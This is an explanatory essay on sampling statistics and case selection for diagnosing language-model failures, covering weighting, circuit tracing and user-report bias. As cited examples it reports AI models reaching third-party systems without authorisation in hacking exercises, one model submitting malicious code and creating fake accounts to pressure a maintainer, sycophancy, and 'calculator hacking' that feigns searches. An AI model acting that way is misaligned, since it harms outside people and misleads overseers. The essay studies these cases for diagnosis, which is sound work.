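Investigators can also use the formula in reverse. If they examine $n$ random failures and none shows a suspected mechanism, the mechanism could still cause up to about $3/n$ of failures, at 95% confidence. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, applies it to side effects that never appeared in a trial and notes that it also works within subgroups. For a subgroup, $n$ is the number of failures examined in that subgroup. If none of 60 failures shows the mechanism, it could cause up to about 5% of failures overall, but if only six of the 60 came from partner apps, it could still cause more than a third of partner failures.

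Published investigations can be small enough to miss a rare mechanism. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes two from OpenAI. One concerned a model that developers had trained to give inaccurate health information and that then behaved badly on other subjects too. The other concerned a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. In each case the researchers compared bad and acceptable replies to the same prompts, using 35 pairs for the first model and 148 for the second. They generated these replies from prompts they had chosen, so the formula doesn't strictly apply. Had the pairs been independent random draws, there would have been about a 5% chance of missing a mechanism behind 8% of the first model's failures, and about the same chance of missing one behind 2% of the second's.

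The 95% figure also applies only to a single mechanism. Suppose half of all failures come from ten mechanisms, each with a 5% share. A set of 59 random failures has a 95% chance of including any given one of them, but a 40% chance of missing at least one of the ten. Investigators who want to catch every mechanism above a certain share therefore need more than $3/p$ failures, and they don't know in advance how many mechanisms there are.

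### Unequal chances of selection

So far every failure has had the same chance of selection. In practice, user reports, filters and access rules make some failures much more likely than others to reach the prompt set. If mechanism $k$ causes a share $p_k$ of failures, and each of those failures has inclusion probability $\pi_k$, then the mechanism's expected share of the set is

$$q_k = \frac{p_k\,\pi_k}{\sum_j p_j\,\pi_j}.$$

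In a hypothetical incident with 10,000 failures, mechanism A causes 7,000, but the error is subtle and few users notice it. Mechanism B causes 2,500 and produces answers so plainly wrong that many users complain. Mechanism C causes the other 500, all at one customer whose contract bars investigators from reading its logs.

| Mechanism | Failures | True share | Inclusion probability | Expected number in the set | Share of the set |
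|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,000 | 70% | 0.5% | 35 | 15% |
| B | 2,500 | 25% | 8% | 200 | 85% |
| C | 500 | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

An investigator who assumed the failures in this set were representative of production would attribute 85% of failures to B. The developer would then fix B and expect failures to almost disappear, but they would fall by only a quarter.

To correct for this, investigators can weight the failures as in the travel developer's stratified draw, a method that Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. Each sampled failure counts as $1/\pi_i$, the inverse of its inclusion probability:

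$$\hat N_k = \sum_{i \in S_k} \frac{1}{\pi_i},$$

where $S_k$ is the group of sampled failures that come from mechanism $k$. Each A failure counts as 200 and each B failure as 12.5, so the estimates are 35 × 200 = 7,000 and 200 × 12.5 = 2,500. This works because a failure that enters the set with probability $\pi_i$ and then counts as $1/\pi_i$ contributes exactly one on average.

C is outside the sampling frame, so its weight would be one divided by zero and the correction can't recover it. The corrected total is 9,500, with A at 74% and B at 26%, and an investigator looking only at the set would see no sign of a gap. Collecting ten times as much data through the same channels would give 350 A failures, 2,000 B failures and no C failures. To learn that 500 failures are missing, the investigator would need a count from another source, such as the customer's own complaint records, and that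 count wouldn't identify the mechanism behind them.

Very small inclusion probabilities also make estimates unreliable. If the customer let investigators see a random 0.2% of its failures, they would expect one C failure but find none 37% of the time. Each one they found would count as 500, so their estimate for C would be 0, 500, 1,000 and so on. That estimate would be right on average but nearly useless in any single sample. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, require a positive inclusion probability for every case and warn that extreme weights make estimates unstable. Their aim is to estimate an ordinary classifier's error rate from a limited number of human labels. In one of their datasets, from a production system, only 0.44% of the classifier's outputs were wrong, so 500 random labels would turn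 up about two errors. Sampling suspicious cases more heavily, then weighting the results to correct for it, made the estimate about six times as efficient as random sampling.

If the conversations came from user reports, investigators don't know the inclusion probabilities and would have to guess how many affected users complained. Any error in that guess becomes an error in the estimate. The drug-safety guide describes a similar problem and cites regulatory guidance against using the rate of spontaneous reports to decide how common a side effect is.

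The same weights could in principle correct attribution scores, though this too is an inference from survey practice. A connection with an effect of 1 on every A failure and 0 on the rest has a plain average of 0.15 over the 235 prompts, although it matters in 70% of real failures. Weighting raises that average to 0.74. But it also lowers the average for a connection used only by B from 0.85 to 0.26, which may push it below the cutoff. Because weighting makes the average reflect the traffic, a mechanism that is rare in the traffic will still have a low score.

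### Present in the set, absent from the circuit

Averaging can drop a rare mechanism even when the prompt set includes examples of it, as the formula for mixed prompt sets implied. Suppose investigators draw 60 random failures, and three come from a mechanism that causes 5% of failures. A connection vital to that mechanism has an effect of 1 on those three prompts and 0 on the other 57, so its average effect is 3/60, or 0.05. Another connection has an effect of 0.1 on every prompt, perhaps because it helps with grammar. A cutoff of 0.08 keeps the second connection and drops the first.

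A larger random sample makes the vital connection less likely to pass the cutoff. A sample of 60 failures will by chance include five or more examples of the mechanism 18% of the time, which is enough. A sample of 600 would need at least 48 examples, but the expected number is 30, so it almost never includes enough.

Changing how the scores are combined helps with only part of the problem. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) takes the absolute values of the scores before averaging, which avoids most of the cancelling between positive and negative scores. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes the same cancellation between positions within a prompt and gives an example in which the most important connection ranks last. But the vital connection in the 60 failures has no negative scores, so its average is 0.05 with or without signs.

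Taking the median would be worse still, because a connection that matters in fewer than half the prompts has a median score of zero. Méloux and colleagues compared several ways of combining scores on a small Llama model whose task was to name a year later than the one in the prompt. The circuit's overlap with a reference circuit was 0.57 when they summed the scores and 0.09 when they took the median. They don't attribute the drop to rare mechanisms, but it shows that a circuit can depend heavily on the method of combining scores, which isn't visible in a circuit diagram.

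Methods for removing noise can also remove rare mechanisms. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found that 9.1% of the connections they scored in GPT-2 on the IOI task had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others. They resampled the prompts ten times, computed a confidence interval for each connection's average score, and kept only connections whose interval lay entirely beyond a threshold. For all six combinations of model and task they tried, this improved the circuits on a benchmark measure that rewards finding connections that help the model do the task. It made four of the six worse on another measure, which tracks how closely a circuit matches the full model.

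Applied to the vital connection, their formula gives an interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.07, so whether the filter keeps the connection depends on the threshold. The interval is narrow because they divide the spread between resamples by the square root of the number of resamples. A more usual interval would use the full spread and run from just below zero to about 0.1, and the filter would discard the connection as noise. This kind of filter can't distinguish an unreliable score from one that is large on three prompts and absent from the rest.

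Dupre la Tour and Mossing average over prompts to reduce noise from particular ones. They keep the 100 features with the largest average difference between bad and acceptable replies, from a dictionary that typically holds two million. A feature that mattered in only one of the 35 pairs would need 35 times the effect of a feature that mattered in all of them to get the same average difference. The top feature was the same for both models and responds to provocative, over-the-top content. Adding it to a well-behaved model's activations produced bad behaviour, so it does cause such behaviour. But averaging favours broad causes like this one and could have missed a narrower one.

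Kramár and colleagues offer a check for components that a quick attribution estimate has missed. They patch random groups of the low-ranked components and use the results to bound the largest effect that could remain among them. However, they define a component's contribution as its average effect over all the prompts, so a component that is vital in 5% of prompts makes only a small contribution, and the check can pass without finding it.

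Tracing each prompt separately avoids the averaging. The method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) needs only one ordinary run of the model for each prompt and no comparison prompt, so a single rare failure yields a circuit. Investigators would still want several circuits to see what they have in common, which is one reason to aim for ten examples. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) also traced prompts one at a time, using 1,000 sentences in which GPT-2 Small had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The sentences fell into two groups according to their template, and circuits from different groups had almost no connections in common.

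Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in endless ways. If so, a failure that users run into through hundreds of phrasings could involve hundreds of mechanisms, each with a tiny share, which would make sampling harder than the table suggests. There are probably fewer mechanisms than that. The copying experiments showed that low overlap between circuits is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, so one explanation may cover ten phrasings even if each has a different circuit.

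### Many failures from one user

The sample sizes above assume independent draws. Draws from production logs often aren't independent, because one person may hit the same failure many times, rewording the request or retrying it the next day. These conversations look like separate failures but probably share a mechanism.

Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size. If each user contributes $m$ failures, then $n$ failures carry about as much information as

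$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Here $\rho$ measures how much more alike two failures from the same user are than two from different users. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if they always share a mechanism. Sixty failures from 12 users, five each, are worth only 12 independent draws when $\rho$ is 1. The chance of missing a 5% mechanism is then 54%, when the investigators believed it was 5%. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the set is worth about 20 draws and the chance of a miss is roughly 36%.

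A single heavy user also distorts the set. Suppose 30 of the 60 failures come from one person and the other 30 from 30 different people, and each person's failures all have the same mechanism. The set covers 31 people, so it has about a 20% chance of missing a mechanism that affects 5% of users. The heavy user's mechanism gets at least half the weight in every average score, even if nobody else has triggered it. A shared system prompt can link failures in the same way, and 50 missing-tool failures from one hotel chain may be poor evidence of how the model behaves with another partner's instructions.

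Investigators can reduce this problem by counting users as well as conversations, if the log has an identifier that links conversations to users. They can also keep one randomly chosen failure per user. Each of the heavy user's 30 failures then has a one in 30 chance of being kept, so any later estimate of how many failures a mechanism causes has to count the kept failure as 30.

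## When are hand-picked cases better than random ones?

Investigators need about 310 random failures to collect ten examples of a mechanism that causes 5% of them. Tracing a model's computation on hundreds of prompts can be too slow, so they may choose a few cases by hand instead, as the travel team did when it kept the 20 clearest complaints. Social scientists have argued for decades about when this is legitimate. Their examples are countries and revolutions, so applying their conclusions to language models is an inference, but they face much the same problem of explaining an outcome from a few cases that take a long time to study.

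### What one case can prove

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, argues that researchers can generalise from a single case, and that a single case study can therefore contribute to science. He also rejects the claims that case studies are useful mainly for generating hypotheses and that they favour what the researcher already believes. In his view, a discipline needs many thorough case studies because they supply its exemplars, the worked examples that other researchers build on.

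His argument is strongest for claims that something exists, because one case can prove such a claim and more examples would add little. Suppose the travel investigators had found one partner conversation with its system prompt intact. They replay it several times, and the false cancellation keeps appearing. When they connect the missing cancellation tool and change nothing else, the failure stops. They then find the components that produce the false claim when the tool is absent, and confirm by patching that the failure depends on them. That one conversation would prove that false cancellations can happen without an earlier confirmation to copy, and refute the team's conclusion that copying explains them all.

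The same conversation doesn't show how common the mechanism is, because the evidence would look identical whether the missing tool caused 800 failures a month or one.

### Failures too rare to draw

Some failures are too rare to appear in any random sample of practical size. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that uses random conversations and is limited to behaviours that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. For rare but severe failures, OpenAI still relies on prompts that people have written or selected to provoke them.

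A more extreme example comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which concerns four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. These were internal transcripts, including tests and training runs, rather than production logs, but the arithmetic would be the same. That is about one incident per 120 million transcripts, so a random sample of a million would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the four.

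The company had found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts from exercises in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. That is one incident per 47,000 transcripts, about 2,500 times the rate in the full collection. But the search missed a set of transcripts from exercises in which the model also had internet access, and one of those contained the fourth incident. Searching where a failure seems possible is far more efficient than sampling at random, but it misses failures where nobody expected them.

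With only four cases, investigators can study them all. But all four incidents took place in exercises built by the same outside partner, and in each one a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet after it had been told there was no connection. A feature shared by all four might therefore come from the model or from how this partner builds its exercises.

### When only a few prompts can be studied

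Random selection protects against bias, but it works poorly in very small samples. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, warn that serious problems are likely when researchers draw a handful of cases at random without first dividing the population into strata. They illustrate this with a variable that ranges from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. If its values are evenly spread, the average of five random cases will be below 0.35 or above 0.65 about a quarter of the time. These errors would cancel out over many repetitions, but an investigation usually happens only once.

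In *Insights and Pitfalls*, Collier and Mahoney (1996) similarly accept that random sampling may create as many problems as it solves when researchers study only a few cases. They accept this even though they largely sympathize with warnings about badly chosen cases, including those from the political scientists King, Keohane and Verba.

Suppose the travel investigators can trace only ten prompts. The missing tool causes one in ten of the failures in their sampling frame, so if they draw ten failures at random, there is a 35% chance that none will involve it. If they deliberately take five from the chat app and five from partner apps, they will almost certainly get some that do, provided the partner conversations replay properly. They are still choosing deliberately, but by where the conversation took place rather than by how clear or striking the failure was. They could also choose the five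 from each group at random.

Dividing the prompts by mechanism would be better still, but investigators don't know the mechanisms yet. Gisselquist, in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, notes that writing on case selection tends to assume that researchers choose systematically from a known population. But in many studies, they have to do substantial work on a case before they know the values of the variables they want to select on. The same is true of a new model failure, so the first few choices are partly guesses.

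### What a set of failures can't show

The main objection to hand-picking is that investigators usually choose cases because of their outcome. An incident prompt set made up entirely of failures is an extreme example. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, illustrates the problem with a researcher who studies the two fastest-growing countries out of seven and finds that both have some factor X. To conclude that X caused the growth, the researcher has to assume that the other five countries have less of it, because if they have just as much, X can't explain why the first two grew faster.

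Geddes tests this on a real debate about whether repressing labour helps countries grow. Several scholars had concluded that it does after studying Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown quickly while their governments kept tight control over workers and unions. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Across this wider group, repression accounted for only 7% of the variation in growth, and the slope was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones. Geddes doesn't claim to have disproved the theory, because a more complex analysis might still find an effect, but the five successful countries were not good evidence for it.

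Choosing cases by something related to the outcome causes the same problem. When Geddes looked only at East Asia, repression appeared to account for 56% of the variation in growth. Nobody had picked those countries for their growth rates, but the region grew an average of 5.2% a year, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa. Investigators who take all their prompts from the product with the most failures could make a similar mistake.

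In the travel assistant's chat app, every copying failure comes after an earlier cancellation in the same conversation. Suppose users cancelled a second booking in 90,000 of the chat-app conversations in the sampling frame, and the assistant failed in 900 of them. An earlier cancellation is then only part of the explanation, because the assistant handled the other 99% correctly. Perhaps the failures happen when the user words both requests in the same way. Investigators who look only at failures can't tell, because they don't know how often the requests also match in successful conversations.

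Investigators may also notice shared features that have nothing to do with the failure. If nine in ten users phrase their requests politely, then 16 conversations chosen at random will all be polite about 19% of the time. An investigator who saw 16 polite failures and no successes might easily suspect that politeness was the trigger.

Geddes points out that a sample selected for one outcome can explain only the differences among the cases in it. Such a sample is still useful for studying failures. From twenty false cancellations, an engineer can learn that some come from copying and others from a missing tool, though not why most conversations of either kind end without a false claim.

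### Why picking the worst cases can hide a cause

Selecting extreme cases can also make a real cause look weak. Collier and Mahoney show this with an invented dataset in which an outcome rises by 0.77 for each one-unit increase in its cause. When they keep only the cases with an outcome of 120 or more, on a scale that goes up to 200, the slope falls to 0.18.

The same thing could happen when a judge grades failures by severity. Suppose a model flatters users more as conversations get longer, and investigators keep only the most flattering replies. Length alone can make a reply flattering enough to keep, but a reply in a short conversation needs some other cause, such as a system prompt that asks for constant encouragement. Among the replies kept, those from short and long conversations look about equally flattering, so length seems hardly to matter.

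Geddes's example and this one lead to opposite mistakes. Someone who reads a few severe cases closely may see that they are all long and conclude that length is the cause, without checking the harmless conversations. A statistical analysis of the same cases may show almost no relationship, leading the researcher to dismiss length. Collier and Mahoney report that King, Keohane and Verba suggest the statistical estimate will be too low on average, so researchers can treat it as a lower bound on the true effect.

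Selecting cases by the suspected cause doesn't have this effect. If investigators choose conversations by length, without looking at how flattering the replies were, the estimated slope should stay the same on average, provided the relationship is a straight line. So investigators who want to measure how much a cause matters can still choose cases deliberately, as long as they choose them by the cause. Collier and Mahoney add that even researchers who only want to explain the extreme cases should in principle look at the wider range.

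### Following the steps inside one case

Defenders of case studies can answer much of this criticism, which assumes that the evidence comes from comparing cases. Researchers can also follow the steps from cause to outcome within a single case, an approach called *process tracing*. For example, someone who thinks that weak unions brought growth to South Korea could look for records of foreign companies citing weak unions when they decided to build factories there. Such records would support the explanation even if the researcher had chosen the country for its growth. Collier and Mahoney call this kind of within-case analysis a crucial tool of causal inference when studying few cases.

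Circuit tracing resembles process tracing, but has the large advantage that investigators can rerun a prompt with one component's activations replaced. Historians can't rerun South Korea's development with stronger unions. The failing prompt and its comparison prompt provide the variation in outcome that a set of failures lacks, but the investigators created that variation, so they test only the causes they thought to vary. Removing the earlier cancellation from a failing travel conversation shows that it mattered there, but doesn't explain why the assistant handled the second cancellation correctly in 89,100 conversations that also contained an earlier one.

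The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a prompt set this way from a single incident. In July 2026, during one of the institute's hacking exercises, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the most severe.

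During the incident, the model had described its targets as simulated characters in the exercise. To test whether this mistake explained the attack, the researchers went back to the moment before the malicious submission. In long agent sessions, a summary periodically replaces the full record, and the researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue while another model simulated the responses to its actions.

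After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with 16 edits, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs. The mistaken belief therefore can't fully explain the attacks. The researchers learned this from one hand-picked case because they varied the suspected cause.

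Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell from that one case whether the behaviour was peculiar to the incident, so they generated 100 varied hacking scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target 60% of the time, and five of the other seven models did so at least once. All the scenarios were hacking challenges with a history of failed attempts, so 60% is not an estimate of how often the model does this in ordinary use. They studied behaviour and written reasoning, not internal activations, and didn't identify a mechanism in the sense used here.

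### Random conversations compared with known failures

OpenAI has compared random and selected prompts directly, though to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release rather than to diagnose its failures. Williams and colleagues had the new model answer randomly chosen turns from the previous model's conversations and counted failures in 20 categories, from hateful content to lying about a tool's results. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4.

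They compared the forecasts with results from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a collection of real prompts chosen because they had caused earlier models to misbehave, as prompts in an incident set usually are. The collection covers nine categories of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over three model changes. In 13 of these, the real failure rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did in seven (54%).

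In the four of the 13 shown here, both methods were right about hate and both were wrong about sexual content, while only the simulation was right about the other two:

| Category and model change | Real failures per 100,000 replies | Simulated failures per 100,000 replies | Failure rate on Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 11.4 → 38.0 | 12.2 → 20.2 | 11.7% → 15.9% |
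| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 35.2 → 19.7 | 26.1 → 14.3 | 1.8% → 4.1% |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 53.0 → 88.7 | 56.2 → 37.8 | 6.6% → 3.9% |
| Extremism, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0% → 0% |

With GPT-5.1, help with violent wrongdoing became much less common in real use but more than twice as common on the selected prompts. A developer who looked only at the selected prompts would have expected the problem to get worse.

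The gap between 92% and 54% is somewhat inflated because Williams and colleagues counted ties as wrong. Three of the selected prompts' six misses were ties in extremism, where those prompts never produced a failure from any model. Without the ties, the selected prompts were right in seven of ten cases. In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, they did slightly better, getting the direction right nine times, compared with eight for the simulation.

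The simulation also did less well against a simple baseline. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared it with the assumption that every failure would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The simulation was closer to the real rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66), partly because many rates barely changed. They had also revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release to make the simulation more realistic, though before they looked at the real failure rates.

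The largest error concerned *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Assuming no change from the previous model would have given 11.0, too low by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, not to the choice of conversations. The travel investigators had the same difficulty with their one partner conversation. Random selection won't help if a failure depends on something the replay doesn't reproduce.

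These results show how well prompts forecast failure rates, not how well they reveal the causes of failures. Prompts that forecast poorly can still be useful for finding causes. GPT-5.1 produced hateful content on 15.9% of the selected prompts but in 38 of every 100,000 real replies. To collect ten failures, an investigator would need about 63 selected prompts or 26,000 random ones.

The likely drawback is that prompts that earlier models failed on will tend to favour mechanisms the new model shares with those models. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so nobody could have collected examples of it from earlier models. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of random simulated conversations would have caught it before release. This is evidence that random conversations can reveal a new kind of failure, although someone would still have to find the mechanism behind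 it.

### Selection by the tool itself

Investigators who start with a random sample can still end up with a hand-picked one, because their tools explain some prompts better than others. One such tool is the *attribution graph*, a diagram of how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples were successes. The figure applies to one model and an early version of the tool, but few interpretability studies report a success rate at all.

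If the tracing tool succeeded on a random quarter of prompts, investigators would lose only time, since they would have to try about 40 prompts to explain ten. But the tool may work better on some mechanisms than on others. Suppose the travel investigators trace 100 false cancellations drawn at random from all traffic, of which 60 come from copying and 40 from the missing tool. Copying involves a few attention heads and a single earlier message, so the tracing tool explains 24 of those failures. The missing-tool failures depend on instructions spread over a long system prompt, and it explains only one. Copying then accounts for 96% of the 25 explained failures, compared with 60% of the full sample.

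Weighting can't easily correct this. The investigators would need to know how often the tool succeeds on each mechanism, but they don't know which mechanisms are behind the 75 prompts it failed to explain.

Researchers also exclude cases their methods can't handle before they begin the analysis. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with file attachments because their software couldn't process them. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from their replays of the incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. These decisions are sensible, and both teams disclosed them, but the researchers will miss any failure that occurs only in the excluded cases.

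Investigators can learn from the prompts their tool fails to explain, because testing for a known mechanism takes less work than finding a new one. In the travel example, they could disable the copying heads on the 75 unexplained prompts and see which failures disappear. If the test works perfectly, the 36 remaining copying failures will disappear, and the other 39 will need another explanation.

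## Which failures do user reports miss?

The travel team's tracing tool could fail only on prompts that someone had already collected. Many failures never get that far. When investigators rely on user reports, a conversation can enter the prompt set only if the user notices the failure, minds it, knows where to report it and bothers to do so. For a mechanism $k$, the inclusion probability is at most the product of four chances,

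$$P_k(\text{notice}) \times P_k(\text{mind}) \times P_k(\text{know how}) \times P_k(\text{bother}),$$

where each chance applies only to users who got past the steps before it.

In the travel example, the losses between the sampling frame and the user reports might have built up like this:

| Step | Copying failures | Missing-tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| In the sampling frame | 900 | 100 |
| The user notices | 600 | 80 |
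| The user minds | 570 | 75 |
| The user knows how to reach the developer | 285 | 15 |
| The user sends a report | 57 | 3 |

In this example, hotel guests are more likely than chat-app users to notice the failure and about as likely to mind it, but few of them know that the developer exists. A "report a problem" link in the partner apps would bring in more of their cases, but it wouldn't help with failures that users don't notice. Investigators see only the bottom row, so they can't tell at which step the other cases were lost.

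### What each step removes

Users can't report a wrong answer that looks right to them. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) calls a failure visible if the user reacts to it and invisible if they don't, and notes that users may even thank the model after an invisible failure. A conversation can contain both kinds. In one example, the user corrects a factual error but doesn't notice that the model has dropped one of their requirements. An investigator who started from that complaint would look for the cause of the factual error and could miss the dropped requirement. User reports therefore over-represent mechanisms that produce obviously broken output and under-represent those that produce plausible mistakes, such as an invented citation in the correct format.

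An agent's failures may go unreported because nobody reads its output. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a production agent system whose 4,286 tests and 827 governance checks kept passing during most of its silent failures. A person looking at the product as a user would found more of these failures than any other detection method. The paper studied failures that the tests had missed, so the tests were bound to do badly, but it argues that this selection doesn't explain how many a person found.

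Some users notice a failure but don't much mind. In the pilot of *MonitrLLM* (2026), where participants rated their own conversations, one person sent 16 follow-up messages and found the answers inaccurate about 10% of the time, but still gave the conversation four out of five. Users can also be annoyed by something that isn't a failure. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) considers badly written prompts and refusals as other possible causes of negative feedback. In the travel example, 90 of the 150 reports did not involve a false cancellation.

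Even users who are bothered by a failure and know how to report it seldom do. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a chat assistant for software developers over nine weeks. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%) and left a rating in only 2% of conversations. Users who can fix a problem by asking again have little reason to complain, so user reports probably miss many small or intermittent failures.

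*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) says users give feedback when something delights them or, far more often, when something breaks. It cites a production system with an estimated quality of 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction. If those figures are shares of good answers, users were about nine times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one, because $(66/17)/(34/83) \approx 9.5$. But this pattern varies between products. About four in five ratings of Anthropic's Claude are positive, and some of those positive ratings are for conversations that a developer would want to investigate.

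### Failures that users approve of

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. For example, Claude might confirm that a user's relatives are conspiring against them, declare a partner "toxic", or write every message the user sends to a romantic interest. They call this *disempowerment potential* because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do.

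The researchers drew about 1.5 million conversations at random from a week of consumer traffic in December 2025. A small model screened out the irrelevant ones, and a larger model rated the remaining 7.35% for severity. About one in 1,300 of all the conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs. Severe cases of the other two types were rarer, but each still occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any type occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software development, the largest category.

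Sharma and colleagues studied user reactions in a different sample of 563,612 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The positive share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for each of the three types.

Ratings were also above average when the transcript showed that a user had adopted a false belief. They were well below average when it showed that a user had adopted the model's moral judgement or acted against their own values on its advice, probably because such transcripts often contain expressions of regret. Users can therefore approve of the model's behaviour at first and complain about the same behaviour later, but Sharma and colleagues point out that many people who regret following advice may never return to the conversation.

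Thumbs-down ratings can still include some such conversations despite their higher approval. Suppose 85% of the ratings for these conversations are positive, compared with 80% overall. They would receive 15 thumbs-down per hundred ratings instead of 20, so a prompt set drawn from thumbs-down ratings would include them at three-quarters of their rate among all rated conversations. Those cases would probably include too many users who had come to regret the advice and too few who were still pleased with it.

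Timing may also explain part of the gap in approval. The share of all ratings that were positive rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and disempowerment potential became more common over the same period. The flagged conversations therefore came disproportionately from months when users gave more positive ratings overall. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, but they compared approval with the average for the whole period.

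The rated conversations also differ from ordinary traffic. In a test on 5,000 of them, the screening model kept 21.6%, about three times the share it kept from the random sample. Sharma and colleagues warn against comparing rates between the two samples. They used rated conversations to study trends because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones.

Disempowerment potential in the rated conversations rose most sharply after May 2025, around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise took months and the researchers don't attribute it to those models. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models could also produce the trend by reducing other complaints. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations show disempowerment potential and 400 are complaints about basic errors. If a new model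 halves the basic errors, 800 ratings remain, and the 50 conversations rise from 5% to 6.25% of the total even though their number hasn't changed.

### When developers train on approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it much more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

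User approval also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. The small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it, and the automated tests generally looked good, although none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' positive response, and later called that decision wrong.

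User feedback also helped expose the problem. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and began restoring the old version on Monday. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback and thanks the people who spoke up. Complaints worked quickly here, but the update had changed the model's personality for a very large number of people at once. A model that flattered only a few vulnerable users would be much less likely to cause an outcry.

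If a developer trains a model to earn better ratings, the failures that remain will tend to be ones that users like or don't notice. Thumbs-down conversations would then become less useful for finding new failure mechanisms. This is an inference from how such training works, and OpenAI didn't test it.

### Searching for worsening moods

Investigators can also look for signs of dissatisfaction in what users write, without waiting for a rating. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with reasoning models as judges. The judges look for past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, consider whether the model did something wrong that might explain the change, and group the problems they find by theme.

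Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. The judges found both problems that users had complained about and some they didn't seem to have noticed. In one conversation, ChatGPT helped a user write increasingly desperate requests for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. In what Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", the judge flagged the conversation because it classified the requests as a sign of user distress.

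In the study of software developers, researchers could use this method to assess the user's sentiment in about 67% of conversations, while only 2% had a rating. The remaining third had only one user message, so the user had no later message in which to react. In the *MonitrLLM* pilot, participants reported failures in 12% of single-message conversations and 30% of longer ones. Since 61.5% of the conversations were longer, about a fifth of all reported failures occurred in single-message conversations, where this method can't be used.

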